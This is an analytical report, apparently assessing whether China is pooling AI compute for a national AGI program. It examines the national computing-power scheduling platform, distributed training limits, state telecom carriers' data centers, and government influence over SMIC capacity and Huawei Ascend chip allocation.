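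Local governments then built faster than customers arrived. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that three western clusters had filled only 34% to 41% of their server racks, and that many western centers stored data but did little computing. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which summarizes a 2025 Reuters investigation, reported that many centers ran at 20% to 30% of capacity. Investors and officials had scrapped more than 100 data center projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

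Scheduling was one response to the empty racks. In June 2023 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, and the carrier China Telecom presented a scheduling platform that connected to China Telecom's own cloud and to those of Huawei and Alibaba. Liao (2023) called it the first national platform of its kind in *CAICT, China Telecom Unveil Country's First National Computing Power Scheduling Platform*. In August 2025 the first ten provincial-level regions linked their local platforms to a national one. They included heavy users of computing such as Shanghai and Zhejiang and energy-rich regions such as Qinghai and Xinjiang, according to Zhu (2025) in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*. Central and local governments, state-owned companies and private investors had founded the national platform and aimed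 to connect all 31 provincial-level regions by 2028.

In April 2026 China's leaders made computing one of "six networks" of basic infrastructure, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground city pipes and logistics. Planners therefore seem to think of computing as a utility for the whole economy rather than as the main input to a secret or urgent project.

Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) gives the official figures for the end of June. China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent" computing capacity, meaning capacity suited to AI, 177% more than a year earlier. (One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second.) More than 70 transmission corridors connected the hubs and other important regions. By September the national platform was extending to all 31 provincial-level regions. Its marketplace had more than 10,000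 business users (up from about 1,000 in July 2025) and 200 providers (up from about 100).

China also has more than one "national" platform. The marketplace belongs to a system that MIIT promotes. Peng Cheng Laboratory has a separate test platform for monitoring and scheduling, which covered about 72% of the country's AI computing capacity by June, according to *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026). Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing has built another platform on its own high-speed links between the eight hubs. MIIT wants the platforms to adopt common standards. But a single program would need one dispatcher with authority over the others, and there is no sign of one three years after the first platform appeared.

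### One job on the platform

Suppose a robotics startup in Shanghai needs 64 chips for a week to adapt an existing model to its machines, and a company in Ningxia, in the northwest, has 64 idle chips. *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, the official construction plan for MIIT's regional nodes, describes how the startup would find those chips. Purple Mountain Laboratories' white paper on the Nanjing platform, *东数西算算网协同调度业务场景白皮书* (2025), goes into more detail. Both describe how the systems are meant to work, so real transactions may be less smooth.

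To list its machines, the Ningxia company first registers with the service center of its regional node and describes its chips, memory and storage. The node assigns the machines a unique identification code and files the code with the national node. From then on, the company's software reports how much capacity is free.

The startup then tells the platform the number and type of chips it wants, the software it uses, the storage it needs and the price it will pay. The platform searches the listings for suitable machines with a suitable network connection. The offer may come through a reseller of other people's capacity, such as a cloud company or telecom carrier.

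Once the startup has a match, the Nanjing system opens a network channel to Ningxia, copies the startup's data and software there, and releases the channel for other customers. The job runs on the 64 chips. When it ends, the system sends the finished model back and deletes the temporary files. The platform meters chip use to bill the startup and pay the owner.

The Ningxia company owns the machines throughout. In the white paper's design, each provider keeps its own operations, management and billing systems. It can serve its regular customers first and list only its spare capacity. It can also buy capacity on the same platform when its own machines are full.

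The uses officials publicize are also ordinary. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) describes a satellite receiving station in the mountains of Hubei that processes its images at the computing center next door. Wang and Wu describe a Hubei hospital that uses the local network to analyze CT scans in under ten seconds.

Hanso writes that the network "facilitates DeepSeek's training and inference" and points to the Wuhu cluster in Anhui. But he cites only a local government notice from February 2025 about the launch of DeepSeek's model in Wuhu, four weeks after the company had released R1 for anyone to download. A data center can run a finished model for local users without having helped train it.

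### Whether the platform can compel an owner

Neither document requires an owner to list its machines, accept a job or remove an existing customer. The wider policy, MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), describes a market-led system that the government promotes. It aims to connect most of the country's "public" computing resources through common standards by 2028. The plan doesn't define "public", but the term seems to mean capacity that owners offer to outside customers. If so, the target doesn't cover the clusters that ByteDance or DeepSeek keep for their own research.

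Other official statements point the same way. Shanghai's guidance on scheduling, *上海市推进算力资源统一调度指导意见*, refers to "guiding" suppliers to cooperate. In June 2026 an NDRC spokesperson said that market forces would play a decisive role in the national network, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). Despite these public statements, officials can still make private requests to data center owners. State-owned carriers, which are among the largest owners, would find such requests especially hard to ignore. But that power would come from ownership or political pressure, and officials would have it even without the scheduling platform.

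The monitoring system gives more reason than the marketplace to suspect a single program. Under the node plan, companies build the parts that match buyers and sellers, while local communications regulators build the parts that assign identification codes and track how the machines are used. In September, MIIT announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide. To requisition chips, China's government would first need to know where they were and who was using them, and it now has much of that information. But it would need the same information to find idle machines for the robotics startup, so the monitoring is only modest evidence of a single program.

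The network's priorities are harder to reconcile with such a program. Zhang Xianghong, who leads a national working group on data infrastructure standards, told Wang and Wu that the network is like a highway where remote surgery gets the emergency lane, while large-model training and film rendering "can wait in line". He was talking about delay. A surgeon's instrument has to respond at once and a training job doesn't, so his remark doesn't prove that officials consider training unimportant. Still, the Manhattan Project had a priority rating that put its orders ahead of everyone else's, and AI training appears to have nothing similar on the computing network.

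DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) includes a simpler explanation from Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China. She describes the network as a way to get more use out of the hardware China already has, because export controls limit what it can buy. A government would have good reason to build a marketplace for idle chips even without an AGI program, and might not build one if it had such a program. The likelihood ratio for the marketplace is therefore close to 1 or slightly below.

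### Why one large training run is different

The startup's job uses the long-distance link only at the beginning and the end, and the 64 chips work side by side in between. A large training run spread over several data centers would need the link throughout.

In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a complete copy of the model on different data. At each step, every copy produces slightly different corrections to its parameters. The sites have to combine these corrections before they continue, or the copies will become different models.

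For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes for each value, the corrections come to 2 terabytes. Purple Mountain Laboratories' links between the hubs carry 400 gigabits per second. There are eight bits in a byte, so one exchange takes:

2 terabytes × 8 ÷ 400 gigabits per second = 40 seconds

If each step needs 10 seconds of computing, the chips will be idle four-fifths of the time. A single exchange would take almost four and a half hours on a rented line of 1 gigabit per second, which Hanso says costs about 160,000 yuan ($22,000) a month.

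The sites can avoid most of the waiting by exchanging changes less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains on its own for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. With an exchange every 500 steps, the sites in this example would compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 40, losing less than 1% of their time. Engineers can reduce the loss further by compressing the changes or by sending them while the next steps run.

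When sites synchronize less often, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them can produce a somewhat worse model than constant contact would. Each site also has to be large enough to train a full copy. With common training methods, a trillion parameters and the values stored with them take up about 16 terabytes of memory, which would fill 200 Nvidia H100 chips before any data was loaded. Training at a useful speed would take far more chips, so scattered, half-empty centers with a few hundred each could not do it. They could instead split the layers of one model among themselves, but then they would have to send intermediate results back and forth many times in every step.

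CAICT draws the line in about the same place. Its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) says that training a large base model from scratch takes a high-end cluster of 10,000 accelerator cards, the boards that carry AI chips. The institute considers small and medium-sized centers suitable for running finished models, and for training or adapting models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer. Most jobs a scheduling platform could send to a half-empty provincial center are of this kind.

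### What training across distant sites has achieved

The engineers behind the Nanjing platform want it to combine data centers. Their white paper has a long chapter on "collaborative training", in which centers with different owners train one model together. The design is for models of around 100 billion parameters or fewer and aims to keep the time lost to communication within 10% of the computing time. The intended customers are small internet companies, industrial firms and researchers who can't find enough free chips in one place. A national AGI program would be unlikely to plan around such customers, though it could later use the same technology.

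In December 2025 the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* reported on a larger demonstration. The Future Network Test Facility, a national research network, had joined computing centers into a pool about 2,000 kilometers across, which reached 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. The facility's director, Liu Yunjie, said that a step in training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters took about 16 seconds on the network and would take over 20 seconds longer without it. The demonstration did combine data centers, but the efficiency figure means little without the number of chips, because keeping a few hundred busy is much easier than keeping 50,000 busy.

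Companies outside China have gone further. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 says the company trained the model on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data center, so distance between data centers does not rule out training a frontier model. However, Google designed and owned all the chips and could reserve them for as long as it liked, while China's network has many owners and many kinds of chip.

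Training on computers that belong to many owners has reached a much smaller scale. In late 2024 the American startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents. In March 2026 a project called Covenant trained one with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, using about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). That took around 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. A run of 10²⁷ operations, roughly 50 times what outsiders estimate GPT-4 took, would be about 2,000 times larger.

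Mixing chip types is also difficult. If fast and slow chips take equal shares of the work in each step, the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software, don't run on CANN, which Huawei's chips use. Tom's Hardware concluded that it was impossible to combine the two in a single, seamless cloud, and that the platform might have to let customers choose their hardware.

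With enough effort, engineers can make different types of chips work together to train a model. In *H2* (2025), researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested the training of a 100-billion-parameter model on a cluster of more than 1,000 chips of several types. They wrote software to translate between the chips and gave each type a suitable share of the work. MIIT's plan calls for mixed clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 cards that can train models with one trillion to ten trillion parameters. At the upper end, that is about 100 times as many chips as in the Shanghai test and a model 100 times as large.

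This passage comes closer than any other in the network's official documents to describing a machine for training frontier models. It is one item in a plan that also covers telemedicine, cloud gaming and standard computing prices, and it sets no date for the 100,000-card clusters.

### What the 2,185 EFLOPS figure leaves out

The headline total makes the network look much more like one enormous computer than it is. By rated output, 2,185 EFLOPS equals about 2.2 million H100 chips. Training runs use only part of the rated output, because chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. At 30% utilization, the country's machines would perform about 6.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second:

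10²⁷ ÷ (2,185 × 10¹⁸ × 0.30) ≈ 1.5 million seconds, or about 18 days

China could apparently complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in under three weeks. This assumes that every AI chip in the country is diverted to the same job, and that chips in Xinjiang and Shanghai work together as well as neighboring chips do.

A single facility is a more realistic case. With 10,000 cards, each rated at 0.8 petaflops (about the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C), the run would take about 13 years at the same 30%. With 100,000 cards, it would take about 16 months.

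Computing totals also depend on the number format, because a chip can do more calculations per second if each number takes up fewer bits. In July Xinhua (2026) specified that the 2,185 EFLOPS are in FP16, a 16-bit format that is common in AI training. Earlier targets used FP32, a 32-bit format. Hanso cites a goal of 300 EFLOPS in FP32 for 2025 and a total of 268 in September 2024. Much of the apparent eightfold increase in less than two years comes from the change of format. An H100, for example, is rated about 15 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32. The older totals also covered ordinary computing, so there is no simple conversion. The change of format doesn't affect the 177% growth over the past year if, as seems likely, MIIT used FP16 in both years.

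Officials also disagree slightly on the total. In August the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave a figure of 2.4 million petaflops (2,400 EFLOPS) for the same date, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The 10% gap could come from different ways of counting, and it is far too small to hide a national AGI program or to be evidence of one.

The official occupancy rate for data centers is even easier to misread. MIIT said in July that 71.4% of the country's rack space was in use. A glossary on the Beijing city government's website defines this rate as racks in use divided by total racks. A rack counts as used once it holds servers, even if the chips sit idle all day. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how much capacity a program could take over without displacing existing users.

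### Signs that would point to aggregation

A large training run would leave different traces from a marketplace, even if the government never announced the run. The table compares the two on four points.

| Sign | Scheduling many jobs | Aggregating for one large run | Public evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Any mixture | Large blocks of one type, or a few types with special software | Many types, with Nvidia and Huawei chips at different sites |
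| Long-distance links | Opened for a transfer, then released | Reserved for the whole run | More than 70 corridors, which many customers share |
| Length of reservation | Hours to weeks | Months, with other users excluded | No known exclusive reservation across several hubs |
| Customers | Thousands | One | More than 10,000 registered businesses |

Uniform chips alone would be weak evidence that the network combines data centers, since any sensible operator prefers them. Reserved links between sites are stronger evidence because they are expensive and most customers don't need them for long. The strongest evidence would be one customer holding several large sites for months while others had to leave. Outsiders might hear about this from the displaced customers.

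Analysts would still need to find out who the customer was. If Alibaba reserved its own data centers in three provinces to train the next Qwen model, it would be doing what Google did with Gemini. If a state laboratory took over sites belonging to Alibaba, China Mobile and a provincial government, that would suggest that somebody had gained the power to assign chips over their owners' objections.

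About 70 new corridors built in two years improved network performance between the hubs by 10%, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026). This doesn't show whether the network combines data centers or only schedules them, because faster links help with both. An average improvement of this size also doesn't suggest that engineers have rebuilt the network around one extremely demanding job.

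### The "ultra-large" clusters

A government that wanted to train one enormous model would find it easier to put the chips in one place than to combine hundreds of data centers. The Five-Year Plan's passage about exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters is therefore a better place to look for evidence of a single program than its passages about the national network.

The number of large computing sites in China is growing. The country had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards at the end of 2025, according to Huanqiu's *报告指出：我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026), and MIIT counted 52 facilities with more than 10,000 by the end of June. Capacity is also becoming more concentrated in the hubs, which had over 80% of the national total in March. But a hub is a region with many sites and owners, and chips in the same region don't automatically form a cluster.

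In July the computer maker Sugon exhibited the Dawning 8000 in Shanghai. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) called it the first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 cards. A machine of that size avoids most of the problems caused by distance and mixed chips. If its cards were as fast as the Ascend 910C, it would have less than 4% of the country's AI computing capacity, but it would be far more useful for training a frontier model than the same number of cards scattered among provincial centers.

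More such clusters are likely whatever Beijing thinks about AGI. MIIT plans for the sector to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, more than four times the June total, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), and large sites are the efficient way to build much of that capacity. Companies that rent out computing also want them. A 100,000-card cluster that sells time to Moonshot, Meituan and a few hundred manufacturers would be a bigger version of the existing marketplace. The evidence for a national program would be much stronger if the state reserved the entire cluster for one lab, especially if that lab paid nothing and its rivals could not bid.

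## State telecom carriers and central enterprises as owners of AI data centers

A government that wanted to give one lab a very large cluster could most easily start with machines it already owned. In China, many of those machines belong to China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, three state-controlled telecom carriers. Their parent companies are central enterprises, so SASAC can tell them what to build without buying shares or seizing chips.

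### Why phone companies own AI chips

Before the AI boom began, the carriers already had much of what an AI data center needs. They own fiber networks and buildings across the country and have rented space to internet companies for years. State ownership also lets them borrow cheaply, though they hardly need to borrow. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports debts of about 8.5 billion yuan, excluding leases, against 479 billion yuan of equity. China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) show free cash flow of 53.9 billion yuan in six months.

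The state carriers' communications business has stopped growing. China Mobile's revenue from communications fell 5.7% in the first half of 2026, partly because of a tax change, while its revenue from AI computing services rose 130%. A privately owned carrier would probably have moved into AI data centers too.

SASAC has been pushing the carriers in the same direction since at least 2024. In February of that year, its chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, told central enterprises to build intelligent computing centers faster, according to China Daily (2024). *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren, 2026) reports that two years later he told them to act as key providers of AI infrastructure, and that SASAC called for more "effective investment" in computing power. *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026) reports that SASAC is also preparing a 2026–2030 AI strategy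 for central enterprises that covers clusters of Chinese-made chips.

SASAC gives these instructions as an owner, and no Alibaba shareholder has ever had that kind of authority. But SASAC mostly asks enterprises to use AI in industry. Central enterprises have developed more than 1,000 applications, and the train maker CRRC has built its own models for rail equipment. SASAC also wants breakthroughs in large language models, along with industrial products based on them. An authority gathering resources for a single AGI program would have little reason to encourage a train maker to build models.

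### Capacity and spending

The table shows what the carriers reported for the first half of 2026. The full-year plans come from Quartr's *China Mobile (941) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026) and China Daily (2026). China Mobile's half-year spending is from Yicai Global's *China Mobile’s First-Half Profit Falls 6.3%*.

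| | China Mobile | China Telecom | China Unicom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity, mid-2026 | 112.7 EFLOPS, some of it rented from others | 70.8 EFLOPS | Over 45 EFLOPS |
| Capital spending, first half | 61 billion yuan | 32.4 billion yuan | 24.1 billion yuan |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 | 136.6 billion yuan | 73 billion yuan | 50 billion yuan |
| Share of the plan for computing | Over 37% of network investment | 35% | Over 35% |
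| Large sites | Several clusters of over 10,000 chips | Four clusters of 10,000 chips | Seven campuses of about 100 megawatts |

The three carriers' capacity totals about 228 EFLOPS, or roughly 10% of the national total of 2,185. The share they own is probably a little smaller. *AI时代的铺路人，中国移动的算力使命* (司库财经, 2026) put China Mobile's capacity at 73.8 EFLOPS in October, which may be the part it built itself. If so, the carriers own closer to 9%.

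The carriers' share of national computing power also seems to be falling. At the end of 2025 they had about 184 of the country's 1,590 EFLOPS. The national total is a National Data Administration figure reported in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Over the next six months the country added about 600 EFLOPS, of which the carriers accounted for about 45. The two national totals come from different agencies, which may count differently, but the gap is large. If Beijing were gathering AI chips in companies it owns, the carriers' share should be rising.

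State ownership of data centers extends beyond the carriers. City governments have computing centers, such as the one in Wuhan, and other central enterprises are building them too. In May, the power company Datang connected a 500-megawatt solar plant directly to its computing park in Ningxia, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026).

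Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent don't publish comparable capacity figures, so this comparison uses spending. If the 37% applies to all of China Mobile's budget, the three carriers together planned to spend about 94 billion yuan ($14 billion) on computing in 2026. That is well below ByteDance's AI budget of more than $23 billion and the nearly $18 billion a year in Alibaba's plan, but more than the 79.2 billion yuan Tencent spent for all purposes in 2025. Companies in other industries are also building at this scale. Envision, best known for wind turbines, has finished what it calls the world's largest single AI computing facility, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026).

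China Mobile is now trying to catch up. It plans to spend more than 100 billion yuan on computing in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *China Mobile Plans 2027 Computing Outlay Above 100 Billion Yuan* (2026). In 2026 it began building three of seven planned "gigawatt-scale" parks, and these three should deliver a total of 1.5 gigawatts. If each card needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts could run 750,000 cards. If those cards were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, they would provide 600 EFLOPS, more than five times China Mobile's current capacity. The company would still have to obtain the cards, which are in shorter supply in China than land or electricity.

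The carriers' total budgets make a crash program less likely. China Mobile and China Telecom both planned to cut capital spending by more than 9% in 2026, paying for computing by spending less on phone networks. China Telecom also pays out 75% of its profit as dividends, nearly 15 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. A government running a crash program could have told the company to spend that money on chips, though a shortage of chips to buy may explain why it didn't.

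### Landlord, service provider or developer

How easily the state could redirect a carrier's data center depends on who owns the servers inside. As a landlord, a carrier supplies the building, electricity, cooling and network connection, and the tenant brings its own servers. Officials would have to take those servers from the tenant to give them to a favored lab. As a service provider, the carrier owns the chips and rents out time on them, so it can reassign the chips when a contract ends. As a developer, it trains models on its own chips and can change how it uses them at any time.

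Most of the carriers' data center business is as landlords. China Mobile earned 19 billion yuan from data centers in the first half of 2026 but only 5.3 billion from AI computing services. (It reported another 49.3 billion yuan from "AI services", a category that includes online shopping and entertainment.)

China Telecom has nearly 8 gigawatts of data center power capacity. At 2 kilowatts per card, its 70.8 EFLOPS of AI chips would need less than 0.2 gigawatts. The rest is for tenants' machines, ordinary servers and future expansion. Using the 8 gigawatts as a measure of state-owned AI compute would overestimate it by a factor of about 40.

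*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a survey of more than 1,000 sites by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts China's total data center capacity at more than 24 gigawatts. The carriers evidently own a much larger share of the buildings than of the AI chips. But the survey also found that the largest internet company leases a fifth of national capacity, or nearly 5 gigawatts. That company is probably ByteDance.

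### Who rents the clusters

The carriers seldom name the customers of their largest clusters, though they publicize some smaller arrangements. China Mobile's center in Chengdu has 1,675 petaflops of computing power for central enterprises and other state-owned companies to store data and train models, according to *Central SOEs urged to ramp up digital efforts* (Ren, 2026). *Inner Mongolia Daily* reported in October that 90% of the computing power at China Mobile's center in Hohhot serves customers in and around Beijing. Those customers could equally be internet companies, ministries or AI labs.

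The terms are just as hard to find, so private deals are the best guide to what is normal. In May 2026, a subsidiary of the manufacturer Hec Tech signed a five-year contract to supply AI computing for 16 to 19 billion yuan to a corporate client that Hec Tech did not name, according to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Pens Second Big AI Computing Services Deal* (2026). The deal suggests that long contracts and undisclosed clients are ordinary in this market.

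China Telecom reports 94% utilization of its AI computing, and China Mobile reports more than 90% for capacity in service, which excludes machines it has not yet switched on. Neither company defines utilization in its results, so the figures may include chips that customers have reserved but aren't using. China Unicom's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) gives a figure of 74%, but for cabinets rather than chips.

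Even so, descriptions of half-empty data centers are out of date for the carriers. Their AI computing revenue has roughly doubled in a year, which would be hard to achieve if many of their machines were idle. Everlyn and colleagues reject the idea that China's data centers are mostly empty, and *People's Daily* described China Mobile's servers in Qingyang, one of the western hubs, as running at full capacity in June.

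### The carriers' own models

All three carriers sell access to AI models, and two have well-known models of their own. The 35-billion-parameter model in China Mobile's Jiutian family ranked second in the world among lightweight models, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026). That is a respectable result, but the largest models from DeepSeek and Moonshot have a trillion parameters or more.

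China Telecom calls its family of AI models Xingchen and has released the language models as TeleChat. In 2024 it announced a trillion-parameter model trained entirely on Chinese chips. The company says that Xingchen has won six contests at AI conferences and that it is working on a new generation of very large models. So a state carrier can train a large model without Nvidia's chips, though the model's size doesn't show how good it is.

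The private labs are still well ahead of the carriers. Everlyn and colleagues name Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and ByteDance's Doubao and Seedance as the models that put China at the frontier, and none from a carrier. The carriers also sell their competitors' models. China Telecom's platform offers 142 large models and China Unicom's offers more than 200. Zhang Dong, a vice president of China Mobile, described the company's role as selling water to the gold diggers, according to 司库财经.

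The carriers' choice of chips limits what they could offer a lab. China Mobile's Guangdong branch is building a computing platform with Ascend 910C cards and no imported equipment, according to TechNode's *China Mobile signs 155 million yuan deal for its compute platform* (2026), and a rule on domestic chips in state-funded data centers pushes other projects toward domestic chips too. TechNode put the platform's output at 160 exaflops, but that exceeds China Mobile's total capacity and can't be right for a $22 million contract. The correct figure is probably 160 petaflops, or about 200 cards. China Telecom's scheduling platform handles more than 20 types of chip, so a lab that took over many of its sites would first have to make very different machines work together.

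### Whether the state could hand the machines to one lab

The more alarming interpretation is that the carriers are a reserve of compute that Beijing could hand to one lab within weeks. Their managers answer to the state, and their machines are already running. In 2026 China Mobile set up an Office of Computing Power to plan and schedule its resources centrally, which would make a handover quicker, though a company with sites in 31 provinces has ordinary reasons to want such an office. No single body has similar authority over all three carriers, and in June a China Mobile product manager told *People's Daily* that it was still an open question whether the country needed a unified scheduling authority.

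A handover would also provide less computing power than the carriers' totals suggest. *Inner Mongolia Daily* called the Hohhot center the largest AI computing center run by any telecom carrier in the world. It has 16,700 petaflops of AI capacity. At 30% utilization, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than six years there, and a run a tenth of that size would take nearly eight months. China Mobile's new center in Jiashan, near Shanghai, has room for a cluster of 50,000 cards. If they were all Ascend 910Cs, the larger run would take two years and eight months. The planned gigawatt parks could complete it much faster, so the possibility of a handover will matter more once they open.

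The other interpretation is that the carriers are building infrastructure because their owner told them to and because they need a new source of income. This fits the evidence from 2026 better, although the carriers' machines are no longer as idle as proponents of this interpretation usually assume. High utilization means that the carriers have real customers, but also that a lab could not take over a large cluster without pushing some of them out.

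Complaints from evicted customers would therefore be strong evidence of a handover, as they would be on the national network. A lack of complaints would be weaker evidence against a program, because the state could build a new site for it instead. China Mobile's latest expansion in Hohhot, with 120 megawatts of power, took only 211 days, according to China Daily's *Modular builds back AI infrastructure* (2026).

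Who the tenant is matters more than how long the contract runs, since private customers also sign for five years. Even a well-known tenant such as DeepSeek could be misleading evidence, because China Mobile and China Telecom have both owned small stakes in it since October, and a supplier has a commercial reason to rent chips to a company it partly owns. It would be more suspicious if DeepSeek paid nothing, or if Moonshot offered a higher price and the carrier refused. The carriers are listed companies, so a very large cluster that earned no money might eventually show up in their accounts as capacity growing faster than revenue.

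Guards and fences are weak evidence, because carriers' data centers often hold sensitive data for governments and banks. A change in publicity would be more informative. The carriers like to advertise their biggest sites, so if one of the gigawatt parks stopped appearing in their announcements just as it was due to open, observers would have good reason to ask who was using it.

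## Government direction of who receives AI chips

Chinese officials can influence which chip designers get factory capacity, which customers get the finished chips, who may import Nvidia's chips, and which chips a state-funded data center may install. The Manhattan Project had first claim on scarce materials, so a similar claim for a chipmaker or AI lab in China could be evidence of a national AGI program.

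### Factory capacity at SMIC

Huawei and most other Chinese chip designers depend on a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For advanced AI chips, they usually use Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), because US rules keep many of these designers from using foundries abroad. In July 2026, 15 chipmakers were competing for SMIC's most advanced production lines, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026).

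The Wall Street Journal article *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, November 2025) reported that the Chinese government had begun to intervene in how SMIC distributes its output, and that officials were trying to give Huawei priority. The sources were anonymous "people familiar with the matter", and the word "trying" leaves open how far the officials had succeeded.

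The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* referred only to SMIC's output. But Tom's Hardware wrote in *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options* that officials were overseeing the allocation of "remaining high-end parts", which sounds as if a ministry were handing out finished chips. Someone who read only that version might conclude that officials were choosing which labs could train large models.

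A second outlet has since supported the original claim. Around the start of 2026, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* cited two people who said that central and local governments help determine how much capacity each chip developer receives. Huawei had the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Sugon and smaller developers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. So officials apparently favor Huawei but also support its competitors. SMIC and Huawei did not respond to Nikkei's questions, and the account still relies on anonymous sources.

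The only detailed figures come from a July 2026 TMTPost column, *华为43%，寒武11%*, and they are weak. The column gives Huawei 43% of SMIC's main line for AI chips, under a five-year contract, and Cambricon 9% to 11%. Most of its numbers have no source, and some are inconsistent. It equates the 43% with 15,000 of 70,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs from which chips are cut), which would be 21%. The 70,000 is a target for the end of 2026, so the shares may refer to a smaller current capacity. According to the column, Huawei's test chips also supplied more than 60% of the data SMIC used to improve the line, which would give SMIC a commercial reason to favor Huawei even without orders from Beijing.

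Memory may limit Huawei's chip production more than factory capacity does. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected Huawei to run short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, before it ran short of SMIC's output. Сизов (2026), in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a shortage of components such as memory would limit production of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT to hundreds of thousands in 2026. If this is right, extra wafers would give Huawei few extra chips, and it would be more useful to know who gets the memory.

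### Who bought Ascend chips in 2026

Steering wafers to Huawei concentrates the manufacture of chips. It doesn't show that one lab receives them, because Huawei sells to many users.

Huawei's share of China's AI chip market is growing. The research firm Bernstein estimated that Huawei had 23% of the market in 2024 and Nvidia had 66%, according to Nikkei Asia. For 2026, Bernstein forecast more than 50% for Huawei and about 8% for Nvidia, according to Huxiu. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that Huawei's Eric Xu said Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China. But even if Huawei made every AI chip in the country and sold them equally to ten labs, the effective number of labs would still be 10.

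Huawei doesn't publish a list of its Ascend customers, so information about who receives the chips has to come from the buyers. TMTPost puts ByteDance's 2026 budget for Chinese chips at 45 billion yuan, including 20 billion for Huawei. Tencent buys more from Huawei than from any other Chinese chipmaker, according to The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026). China Mobile's computing platform in Guangdong also uses Ascend chips.

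The largest known order is DeepSeek's. The company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is about a fifth of the 805,000 Ascend chips of all types that Patel and colleagues estimated Huawei would ship in 2025. The order may be evidence that the state favors DeepSeek, especially since the state's AI fund owns shares in the company.

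DeepSeek's order looks more like a very large purchase than a state allocation. DeepSeek wants more of Huawei's best chips than Huawei can make, and the order could take over a year to fill because Huawei is also serving other customers and trying to export small quantities. A lab with first claim on the country's chips would not have to wait while Huawei exported some of them. One of Bloomberg's sources also thought China could have several clusters of this size by the time DeepSeek's opens.

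DeepSeek reportedly intends to use the chips to answer users' questions and has no current plans to train on them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well and DeepSeek could change its plans. On September 30, DeepSeek also released a full set of software tools for Ascend chips that anyone can use. This is stronger evidence, because it would be odd for DeepSeek to make the chips more useful to its rivals if the state meant to reserve them for DeepSeek.

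Huawei's growing share could still make a single program easier to start. Officials who wanted to redirect most of the country's new chips would need one supplier to cooperate instead of a dozen. Huawei also trains its own AI models, called Pangu, and could keep more chips for itself, but so far it has been selling them to companies with competing models.

### Permission to buy Nvidia's chips

Beijing has changed its position on Nvidia several times. In the summer of 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with US rules. That September the internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In December the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200, but Chinese authorities were slow to let it in. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that only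 a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

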